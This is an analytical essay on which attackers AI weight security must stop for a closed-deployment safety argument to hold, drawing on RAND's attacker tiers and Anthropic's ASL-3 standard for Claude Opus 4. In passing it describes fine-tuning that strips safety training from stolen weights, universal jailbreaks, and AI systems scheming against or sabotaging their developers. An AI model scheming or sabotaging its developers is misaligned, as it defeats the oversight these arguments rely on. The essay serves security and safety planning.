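# Which attackers AI weight security must stop for a closed-deployment safety argument to hold

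## Closed-deployment safety arguments and the RAND scale of attackers

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Training is expensive, but anyone who has a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Many developers of the strongest models keep the weights private and use closed deployment, in which customers send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner and get answers back. Whoever runs the servers can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts. That control matters most when the model could help someone do great harm, for instance by guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon.

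A developer may argue that its model is safe because its deployment is closed. The argument fails if someone who would misuse the weights steals them. Stopping every attacker is expensive and perhaps impossible, so the developer has to decide which ones its security must stop. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale of attackers that gives developers and governments common terms for making that decision.

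### What a thief leaves behind

Many of a closed model's safeguards are software or company procedures separate from the model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitors that flag suspicious accounts, identity checks, and limits on who may use the model. The developer runs these safeguards, so a thief who copies the weights to other machines can run the model without them, and nobody at the developer sees what the thief asks. The US telecommunications agency NTIA described the same effect for models with published weights. People can run these models on their own or rented machines, which leaves less room for monitoring than access through a developer's interface.

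Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, changes the weights, so a stolen copy retains its effects. Whoever holds the copy can easily undo them. Fine-tuning, a much shorter additional round of training, removes current safeguards "with ease", according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which cites experiments from 2023. Even harmless fine-tuning data can have this effect, according to a survey of the field in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026). The survey also lists attempts at safeguards that a holder of the weights could not easily undo, including training that resists tampering and the removal of dangerous material from the training data. A safety argument based on these would still hold after a theft to the extent that they work. But *An Example Safety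 Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes some developers as planning to rely on safeguards such as monitors and refusal training.

Theft also spares the thief nearly all of a model's cost. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

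The developer also cannot take back a stolen or leaked copy. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, which is compatible with RAND's count if a leak is not a theft. The report likens stolen closed weights to openly released ones, except that the stolen weights might come without any of the mitigations. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart ranks losing safety training and control over who uses the model as much more serious than losing expensive intellectual property.

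### The premise about theft

Developers increasingly use safety cases to explain why they think a model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a safety case as a report that reasons step by step from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". The operational context matters here because theft of the model's weights changes it.

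Google DeepMind's paper distinguishes two forms of safety case for misuse. An inability case rests on evidence that the model cannot give dangerous help at all. It survives a theft, provided the developer tested the model about as hard as a thief would, with fine-tuning and without safeguards that mask what the model can do. A control case concedes that the model is dangerous and relies on measures that keep the danger from bad actors. When those measures exist only in the developer's own deployment, the case is a deployment-specific safety argument. A short one runs like this:

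1. Some people who had the bare model could cause a severe harm that they probably could not cause otherwise.
2. The developer offers the model only through servers on which its safeguards run.
3. The safeguards stop nearly everyone who seeks that help through the servers.
4. **Nobody whom the weights would enable to cause the harm will obtain them.**
5. So the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of the harm.

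Premise 1, the capability claim, covers what the model can help someone do, and premise 4 covers theft. Premise 4 is easy to leave unstated, but *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) makes it explicit for a related kind of argument, about AI systems that might secretly work against their developers. Such arguments assume that the control measures operate at all times, and the paper names stolen weights as a major reason this assumption might fail. It concludes that security must match the level of interest from potential adversaries, including insiders and states. This is one way to choose which attackers to stop, but premise 4 does not quite require it, because the people who most want the weights may not be the ones who would do the harm.

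The attackers to exclude are those whose possession of the weights would make the conclusion false. A little arithmetic shows who they are. Write *s* for the risk that comes through the developer's servers. For each actor, write *p* for the probability that it obtains the weights and *u* for its uplift, here the increase in the probability that it causes the harm once it has them. While the numbers are small, the risk that the model adds is roughly

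added risk ≈ *s* + *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*u*₃ + …

Tests of filters and monitors provide evidence only about *s*, and a developer could reduce *s* to zero and still be wrong about line 5. An actor whose *u* is close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum, even if it is very good at stealing. If an actor's *u* is large, the developer has to make *p* very small.

### Five tiers of operation

Estimating *p* requires a description of what thieves can do. RAND defines five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind an attack.

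| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers' untargeted "spray and pray" attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the organisation | Many individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
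| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no prior access, or an insider's existing access | Renowned criminal groups; well-resourced terrorist organisations; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and more | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
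| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states most prioritise |

Each budget covers a single operation, and each row is a rough ceiling, since the definitions cover operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one they describe. The tiers are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. RAND treats them as thresholds along a continuum, and where a tier's title and definition conflict, the definition takes precedence. For example, a company that put ten professionals and a million dollars into stealing a rival's weights would be mounting an OC3 operation, even though that tier's title refers to crime syndicates.

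RAND classifies operations rather than the actors who run them. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run OC5 operations only against the few targets they care about most. The same state can therefore belong in either tier, depending on how much it wants a developer's weights compared with everything else its agencies could be doing. Similarly, RAND counts an untargeted attack by a capable hacker group as OC2 and a concentrated effort by a well-known criminal gang as OC3.

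A phrase like "an OC5 state" describes a state's skill, but a developer also needs to forecast how much priority the state will give to stealing the model. That priority is hard for outsiders to observe, and it can change in a few months even if the state's skill does not, for example because the model has become more useful to its armed forces. A cautious developer might plan for the heaviest operation the state could mount, and a less cautious one for the operation it probably would mount. For a strong state, the two policies can differ by a whole tier and a great deal of money.

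The number of attempts also matters. If a single OC4 operation had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts would be about 64 per cent. RAND's estimates each cover one operation, and RAND notes that where many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher.

### Five levels of security

RAND set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of the five attacker tiers. Each level describes a system meant to thwart operations of its tier, though the exact wording varies by level.

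| Level | What RAND expects of the system | Some of the measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication; commercial security products |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most" professional opportunistic efforts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | Staff reach the weights only through interfaces that hinder copying; two independent security layers |
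| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the top institutions | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND predicts that a system at any of the first four levels will likely stop most of the attacks that level covers. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, though it has since published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for facilities meant to meet it. A system at SL4 that stops most standard state operations still lets some through, and a strong state can run more than a hundred a year. RAND also puts no percentage on "likely" at any level. A developer that cites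 a security level in support of premise 4 can therefore say that probably nobody will steal the weights, but the formula above needs a number that RAND does not supply.

A security level can also refer to either a goal or a benchmark. The goal is to thwart operations of a given tier. The benchmark is RAND's estimate of the minimum measures a system would need to meet that goal, and RAND does not present it as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts the goals but explicitly not the benchmarks. Two companies that both claim SL3 may therefore have quite different protections, and the claim is unclear unless the company says which sense it means. In either sense, blocking only some kinds of attack achieves little, because RAND stresses that different kinds can be independent routes to the weights. One forgotten, badly guarded copy defeats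 strong security everywhere else.

### How RAND built the scale

The scale is based on expert judgement. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion gives 31): twelve information-security specialists, six from US national security and six from industry; fourteen senior staff of leading AI companies, eight of them in security; four independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies; and two experts on insider threats. With the interviewees' help and a review of published sources, the researchers first drew up the five tiers, then compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The vectors range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, bugged equipment and military takeover. A technique was included if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented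 on it called it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that are not public.

The experts then scored the feasibility of each attack vector for each tier of attacker from 1 to 5. They assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 security, and that the attacker was the actor in that tier who was best at the technique. RAND circulated tentative scores for comment and then held in-person workshops. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought mistaken. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published figures are therefore only rough averages, which RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. When an expert thought something infeasible but documented attacks showed otherwise, RAND relied on the documented attacks.

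RAND used the scores to assign each protective measure to a security level, choosing the lowest level whose matching attacker tier scored above 1 on the attack that the measure blocks. It then revised the lists over rounds of consultation, adding redundancy in case one control fails.

This method is useful for building a broad catalogue of attacks, most of them backed by real examples, and a defensible ranking of who can carry them out. Eight of the vectors were rated infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a security team can see which attacks it must add to its plans when it defends against states. The experts largely agreed about the lower tiers and about the measures in SL1 and SL2.

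RAND's scores cannot yield the probability that a given attacker will steal a given company's weights. Each score covers one step of an attack on an average company in 2024, whereas a theft takes a chain of steps against a particular company. Nobody tested the benchmarks by attacking a system built to meet them. Experts also disagreed about the top of the scale, where the stakes are highest. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because their opinions differed so widely, the central view is weak evidence for premise 4 when the attackers that must be stopped include states.

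RAND gives reasons to expect that its scores are too low. Most advanced attacks never become public, and a state that already has a stock of software flaws unknown to the public needs few additional resources to use them again. RAND also assumed that a hostile state is foreign and works in secret. Developers in a country whose intelligence services use state power against companies within its borders have a harder problem than the tiers suggest.

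### From a capability claim to a required tier

RAND does not say which model needs which level. The levels connect security measures to results, but they do not in themselves "imply what security outcomes are required", so somebody else must choose the result. RAND kept to that position two years later in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). That paper used a workshop of twenty experts and a list of 44 attack vectors to extend the scheme to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It calls the framework descriptive and frames it around the conditional question of what it would take to "secure insight X against an adversary with capability level Y". It adds that an organisation might well pursue level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

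Stolen insights also matter to the safety argument, because a thief could use them to build a similar model without the safeguards. That takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately. Still, a careful version of premise 4 would cover both kinds of theft.

A simple matching rule fills the gap that RAND leaves. For a given capability claim, an analyst lists the actors for whom having the weights would make the harm significantly more likely, and judges the highest tier at which each would attack the developer. The highest of these tiers is the required tier, and the developer needs at least the security level with the same number. The maximum is enough because both the tiers and the security levels are cumulative.

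Take an invented case: a model that can guide someone through the production of a known pathogen, and three actors who might want it.

| Actor | What the weights would change | Operation it would mount | Exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone amateur with a grudge | A great deal; the amateur lacks the knowledge | OC1 | Yes |
| A well-funded extremist group | A great deal; the group has money and no scientists | OC3 | Yes |
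| A state with an old weapons programme | Very little; its own scientists know all this | OC4 | No |

The required tier is OC3, so the developer needs SL3. The state is the most capable of the three potential thieves, but it is excluded because the weights would not make it more dangerous in this respect. That would change if the model could help design a pathogen that the state's scientists could not produce themselves. Security would then have to stop the state too, and it might want the weights enough to mount an OC5 operation. If the extremist group would spend only a few weeks and a few thousand dollars on hacking, the required tier would fall to OC2.

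Meeting the required tier does not by itself make the safety argument's conclusion true. Suppose the extremist group has a 0.1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack in a given year without the weights and a 2.1 per cent chance with them, an uplift of 2 percentage points. Suppose also that the group has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights under SL2 and a 5 per cent chance under SL3. The model then adds 1 percentage point of risk under SL2 and 0.1 points under SL3. Even under SL3, this doubles the risk from the group. Somebody has to decide whether that increase is acceptable, because the matching rule does not determine this.

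Google reasons in much the same way in its April 2026 framework. One of its thresholds covers models that give actors with low to medium resources significant help in causing severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Google accepts that the theft of such a model's weights could be highly damaging, but argues that the actors who would gain most are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the OC3 level. It recommends "Security level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-government attackers.

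### Whose uplift, whose copies, whose staff

Applying the rule takes judgements that neither the rule nor RAND's scale provides, so people who agree on both can still differ by two tiers on which attackers security must stop. Someone must decide whose uplift counts and how much of it is "significant". RAND's tiers measure the ability to break in, not the skill to use what is stolen. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets the tiers beside a scheme from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which separates individuals from groups and rates them on biological research and on several AI skills, such as customising a model. The rule requires both ratings for the same actor, because a ransomware gang may score high on theft and low on biology, while a bitter laboratory technician may be the reverse. Applying the rule also requires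 judging how much a model would help states that already have weapons programmes. The toy case assumed that such a state gains almost nothing, but a model might save it years or let it work with fewer people who could leak the secret.

A thief may also pass stolen weights on to others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with the weights could strip the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained model at scale. If the state in the toy case did this, the amateur would get the weights without attacking anyone. The state's own uplift would still be close to zero, but its theft would raise the amateur's *p* almost to 1, so the state would belong among the attackers to exclude and the required tier would rise from OC3 to OC4. A state has some reason to keep a stolen advantage to itself and hide the theft, while a criminal group has reason to sell, as Brass-Gershovich and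 colleagues suggest of thieves who cannot use a stolen insight themselves. Any thief could also lose the weights to another thief or through a careless employee. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, so there is no record from which to estimate how often a first theft would lead to a second holder.

An employee with legitimate access may need no money or hacking skill to steal the weights, and RAND puts such insiders in OC3, along with criminal syndicates. If that classification is right, and a single employee might help a would-be mass murderer or become one, there is reason to require SL3 for any model that would make such a person much more dangerous, even if the outside attackers are weak. A lower level may be enough if insiders are treated as a separate problem, with remedies such as background checks. In the toy case, adding such an insider would change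 nothing, because the extremist group already makes SL3 necessary. Without the group, the insider alone would raise the requirement from SL1 to SL3.

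## The view that only attackers made more dangerous by the model need excluding

A safety argument concerns a particular harm, and a state that can already cause that harm gains little by stealing the model. This is why, under the matching rule, security in the toy case did not have to stop the state. A developer that accepts this reasoning identifies the attackers who would become more dangerous with the weights and builds its security to stop them.

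Anthropic adopted this reasoning in its ASL-3 Security Standard and first applied it in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It listed the attackers it meant to stop and those it did not, and explained why it divided them that way, so outsiders can check each step.

### Why a developer might ignore the best thieves

The formula for added risk shows why this view is appealing. Suppose a state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights, and having them raises the probability that it attacks with a known pathogen by 0.01 percentage points. The state then adds 0.005 percentage points of risk. The extremist group from the toy case adds 0.1 points under SL3, twenty times as much. A developer that spent its next million dollars on stopping the state would be addressing the smaller risk, and the one that the money would reduce least.

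Attackers who could steal the weights also tend not to need them. An organisation that can pay a hundred hackers for a year can usually pay microbiologists too. Someone who needs an AI model to explain basic laboratory technique probably has neither hackers nor microbiologists. Where skill at theft and skill at making weapons go together, moderate security removes most of the risk, because the attackers the model would help are weak thieves.

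The number of people with unguarded access to the model also matters. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that its worry about novices involves "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". It considers a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, more likely than theft to cause this. If a state steals the weights and doesn't share them, only one more organisation gains unguarded access, and it already has experts.

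In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be beyond what developers could achieve. So if premise 4 had to cover every state, no developer could have supported it for any model with a dangerous capability, however little a state stood to gain from that model. Anthropic's policy instead calls for safeguards in proportion to a model's risk, with the strictest reserved for the riskiest models.

### Whom the ASL-3 Security Standard covered

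The policy pairs capability thresholds with standards of protection. A standard applies when a model reaches the matching threshold, or when Anthropic cannot show that the model is well below it. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and governed the release of Opus 4. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it named the attackers. The last column below gives the nearest RAND tier for each. The match is approximate because Anthropic listed kinds of attacker, while RAND's tiers classify operations.

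| Attacker | In scope? | Nearest RAND tier |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists and criminal hacker groups | Yes | OC1 to OC3 |
| Organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | Yes | OC3 |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | OC2 |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Yes | OC3 |
| Employees with such access, or whom a state has compromised | No | OC3 or above |
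| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | No | OC4 |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No | OC4 or OC5 |

The line runs between OC3 and OC4, apart from the split between two kinds of employee, which Anthropic introduced in an amendment that May. The ten or so non-state groups are those that can build new attacks from zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

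Anthropic's stated reason for leaving out the state programmes and the ten groups was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". If the tests instead showed that a model would substantially help a state's weapons programme, Anthropic expected to require the next standard, ASL-4, whose security requirements would protect against theft by states.

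### From capability claim to required tier: Claude Opus 4

The capability claim at issue was that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said he had in mind a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who might make a far more destructive weapon with the model's help.

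Anthropic never established that Opus 4 could do this. Its main experiment gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The system card, the document of test results published with the model, gives average scores of 25 per cent without Opus 4 and 63 per cent with it, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's threat analysis had put acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8 or below and significant additional risk at 5 or above, so the result was just within the acceptable range. Every participant still made errors that would have caused the plan to fail.

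Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model for three days also reported substantially more risk in parts of the process. On a long virology task the model scored 0.83, and Anthropic treated any score above 0.80 as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. The company therefore could not rule the claim out, and its policy required it to act as though the claim were true. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's description of this step as "precautionary and provisional" and ask whether such evaluations track the real danger.

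To test whether a model meets the threshold, Anthropic considers attackers who have funding and up to a year but no initial expertise, and compares what they could do with the full model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Some of these attackers are lone amateurs, who would mount an OC1 operation at most. Others belong to terrorist organisations, and RAND places the well-resourced ones in OC3. OC3 is the highest tier among the actors the model would help, and it is where Anthropic's standard draws its line.

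That leaves the states. Before release, Anthropic had to check that Opus 4 did not also need ASL-4 protections. The relevant threshold covers models that would substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, which Anthropic defined as helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to a world-class state bioweapons team. Three pieces of evidence bore on this:

- On six short tasks in computational biology, Anthropic's models fell clearly below the level of concern in four.
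- On questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41. Anthropic calls this weak evidence.
- One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days asking for help with designing weapons. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but about as much as Sonnet 3.7 had given.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was far from the threshold. It was probably right, because people using the model still made fatal errors in a written plan, so the model is unlikely to have helped a state's own weapons scientists much. But two days with one expert, two sets of tasks and a comparison with an older model are modest evidence for a premise that lets a developer exclude every state attacker.

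Anthropic's tests also do not quite match its reason for excluding states from the attackers it must stop. It said states would gain nothing *meaningful* from the model, but it tested whether they would gain something *substantial*. A model could give a state meaningful help that is less than substantial. The difference hardly matters for Opus 4, but the same security standard had to cover every later model up to the next threshold, and the last of those would help a state much more than the first.

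The stated reason fits the ten non-state groups worst. They stand out for their ability to find new software flaws and build attacks from them, which has no bearing on whether they know any biology. A hacking group with a state's money and no scientists might gain as much from the model as the extremists in the toy case. Anthropic may have assumed that such groups want money or secrets and have no interest in causing plagues. That assumption would be reasonable, but it is about motive, so no test of the model can confirm it. The same holds for a state with good hackers that has never had a weapons programme.

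### One set of weights, several harms

Anyone who steals the weights gets all of the model's capabilities. The argument about Opus 4 and novices covers only one harm, and the model may help a state considerably with other harms even if it doesn't help with that one.

Cyber operations are the obvious case in which a model could make states more dangerous. The 2025 policy set no formal threshold for cyber operations and promised continuing assessment instead. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic said the more severe danger it was watching for was a future model that lets states with few resources operate like the best hacking groups in the world. ASL-3 security did not cover states, so a developer that chose its required tier from the biological claim alone would have protected such a model against criminals but not against the intelligence agencies it helped most.

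The view is harder to apply to AI research. The policy's first threshold for this capability was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company required only ASL-3 security for such a model. It explained that the danger at this level was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which generally does not depend on theft. This is consistent with the uplift view, since a thief adds nothing to the risk of sabotage at Anthropic. The answer changes if the harm is that a rival builds more powerful systems sooner and with less care. *AI Security Priorities* warns that adversaries who steal weights could wipe out years of technological lead and intensify the race between countries. The theft itself would bring this harm closer, so the actor to stop would be a state or a foreign company.

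Foreign developers want what these models can do. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. The firms allegedly used the models' answers rather than their weights, so the accusation does not show that anyone has tried to steal weights. It does suggest that stolen weights would be valuable to a rival, because they would give it the whole model.

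A defender of the uplift view can accept all this and apply the matching rule separately to each harm. The biological argument might need SL3 and the cyber argument SL4. Since both depend on protecting the same weights, the developer would have to meet SL4. Anthropic's policy did something similar for its formal thresholds. A model able to speed up AI progress dramatically would have needed at least ASL-4 security, whatever its knowledge of biology. In 2025 the policy had no such threshold for cyber capabilities.

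The model's other uses also weaken the biological argument on its own terms. A state might mount an OC4 or OC5 operation because it wants a model that is better at hacking or can speed up its research, regardless of what the model knows about pathogens. The stolen weights could still help novice terrorists, so the biological risk would depend on whether the state kept them to itself.

### When the state's copy reaches someone else

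Suppose the state might pass the weights on, deliberately or not. Let *p* be the probability that the extremist group steals the weights directly, *q* the probability that the state steals them, and *r* the probability that the state's copy, if it has one, later reaches the group. The group's total chance of getting the weights is then roughly *p* + *qr*, as long as these probabilities are small.

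When the developer is at SL3, the group has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights itself. If the state has a 40 per cent chance, and one state copy in ten eventually reaches the group, the route through the state adds 4 percentage points, raising the group's chance from 5 to 9 per cent. At SL4, suppose the group's direct chance falls to 1 per cent and the state's to 5 per cent. With the group's uplift still at 2 points, the added risk in percentage points is as follows:

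| Chance that the state's copy reaches the group | Added risk at SL3 | Added risk at SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 10 per cent | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.07 |

If the developer can accept at most 0.1 points, SL3 is enough only if the state never loses its copy. With a one-in-ten chance of leakage, the developer needs SL4, and the required tier moves from OC3 to OC4. Under these assumptions, the state contributes as much risk as the group's own hackers once *r* reaches one in eight.

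*r* is larger than it may first appear, for two reasons. First, it accumulates over time. If a state has a 3 per cent chance of losing control of the weights in any year, the chance that it loses them within ten years is about 26 per cent. Second, a leak can reach more than one recipient. If the weights became public, every would-be attacker could have them, including amateurs who could never have bought them, and the developer would have to add up the uplift to all of them.

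### Evidence on onward spread

No theft of weights has been publicly confirmed, so the evidence comes from related cases. The closest in subject are the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a compressed version of a Mistral model, and the company's chief executive said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it.

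These cases show how quickly a leaked copy spreads, but they are much weaker evidence about *r*. Meta and Mistral had given the weights to outsiders who had modest obligations and little to lose. An intelligence agency that had spent a year and ten million dollars on a theft would guard its copy more carefully.

Secret hacking tools are a better comparison on that point, because states pay a great deal for them and want to keep them to themselves, yet some have still leaked. In the best-known case, which the blog post *The Coruna Leak (2026)* recounts, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the US National Security Agency's tools in 2017, and one of them, EternalBlue, went into the WannaCry ransomware. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry, so the tool went from one state to the public and then to another state, which used it the way criminals do.

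In a more recent case, Peter Williams, general manager of a US defence contractor that made hacking tools, stole material over three years that included at least eight components intended only for the US government and selected allies (US Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*). He sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises itself as a reseller. Uren (2025) reports that the broker claims to supply buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. A court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million (US Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*).

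Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, is the closest example of a hacking tool passing all the way from a state to criminals. It combined 23 flaws into five complete attacks. Daring Fireball's *Google’s Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026) quotes Google's account that, during 2025, a customer of a commercial surveillance company used it first, then a suspected Russian espionage group, and then a profit-seeking group in China. It is less certain that a state originally owned the kit. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* collects the press reports. In one, a co-founder of the security firm iVerify judges from the code that the kit is very likely a US government tool. In another, two former employees of the contractor L3Harris trace at least part of it to the company's hacking division, where Williams worked. Nextgov/FCW's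 *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports the Williams sales as fact but Coruna's American origin only as a possibility.

These cases don't give us a rate, because states hold a large and unknown number of hacking tools and we can't see the ones that never leaked. The cases show that *r* is above zero even for a state with strong reasons to keep its secrets and long practice at doing so, but not whether it is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

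Hacking tools and weights also differ in ways that have opposite effects on *r*. An attacker has to send a hacking tool to the target's device, where a defender may find and copy it. Google recovered all of Coruna this way. A state can use stolen weights for years on its own isolated computers without showing them to anyone. Weights are also enormous files, so they are harder to smuggle out than a few megabytes of code. On these grounds *r* should be lower for weights.

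On the other hand, a leaked hacking tool becomes less useful as people update their software. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) notes that Apple had already fixed all the flaws Coruna exploits by the time Google saw the kit in use, so it threatened only phones with older software. No update can disable a stolen model, so a leak of weights may be less likely than a leak of hacking tools but do more lasting damage.

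### A state's interest in secrecy

Defenders of the uplift view have a good reply to the leakage objection, which is that a state has reasons not to share a model it has stolen. It steals the model to get ahead of others, and it loses that advantage by sharing it. Disclosure would also alert the developer, who could then fix the weakness that allowed the theft, and it might bring sanctions or retaliation. Few governments would sell a model that could help a terrorist start a pandemic, because the pandemic could kill their own citizens.

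This reply deals well with deliberate sharing but poorly with unintended loss. The US government had the same interest in secrecy, but that interest did not restrain Williams, who had his own reasons to sell. Every engineer who maintains the stolen model and every contractor who helps run it might copy it. Other states' agencies would also have a new target, possibly one less well defended than the original developer.

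The state's interest in keeping a stolen model secret also fades. The model is most valuable to the state while it is among the best available. Two years later the state may have something better and guard the old one less closely, and an agency might hand it to a friendly militia for some unrelated purpose. The model could still guide a novice through building a weapon as well as before, though the theft would matter less if equally capable models were freely available by then.

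### The computing power a recipient would need

A second reply is that most people could not run a large model even if they had it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, which is barely enough. Renting those chips for a month of continuous use would cost about $17,000, assuming a rate of $3 per chip per hour.

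That would stop some amateurs but not the extremist group, which has money. An amateur could pay less than the monthly figure, because one person asking questions does not need the server around the clock, and a hundred hours would cost $2,400. Compressing the model also reduces the computing power needed, with some loss of quality, and the Mistral model leaked in compressed form. Users do not each have to run a copy, because one holder with a server could sell unfiltered access to hundreds of people who have only laptops. The need for computing power therefore limits who benefits from a private leak, but it gives much less protection once somebody sets up such a service.

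### Jailbreaks as the likelier route

Anthropic would probably reply, as it does in its change log, that a novice is more likely to get unguarded help through a universal jailbreak than through stolen weights. If so, a developer worried about novices should spend on its filters before spending on stopping states from stealing the weights.

The comparison is fair, but it leaves out how long each exposure lasts. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025), whereas a public leak of the weights is permanent. Suppose that users find one universal jailbreak a year and have two weeks of unguarded access before Anthropic fixes it. Suppose also that there is a 4 per cent chance in the same year that a state's stolen copy becomes public, and that the model would stay dangerous for three years afterwards.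 The expected exposure from the leak is 4 per cent of 156 weeks, or about six weeks, three times as much as from the jailbreak. If the chance of a leak were a tenth as high, at 0.4 per cent, the expected exposure would be about four days and Anthropic's ranking would hold.

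## The view that frontier weights must be safe from the strongest states

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, stronger security came after the test result. This order works if a developer can add security about as fast as the danger appears. SL5, the level for stopping top-priority operations by the strongest states, needs shielded buildings and specially designed chips, which take years to make. A developer that waited for a test result before ordering them could end up with a model that a state badly wants and no secure place to run it.

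Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's scale, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States should therefore start now. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, is trying to do part of the work. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it, and about a hundred engineers and security specialists, some from leading AI developers, contribute. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026.

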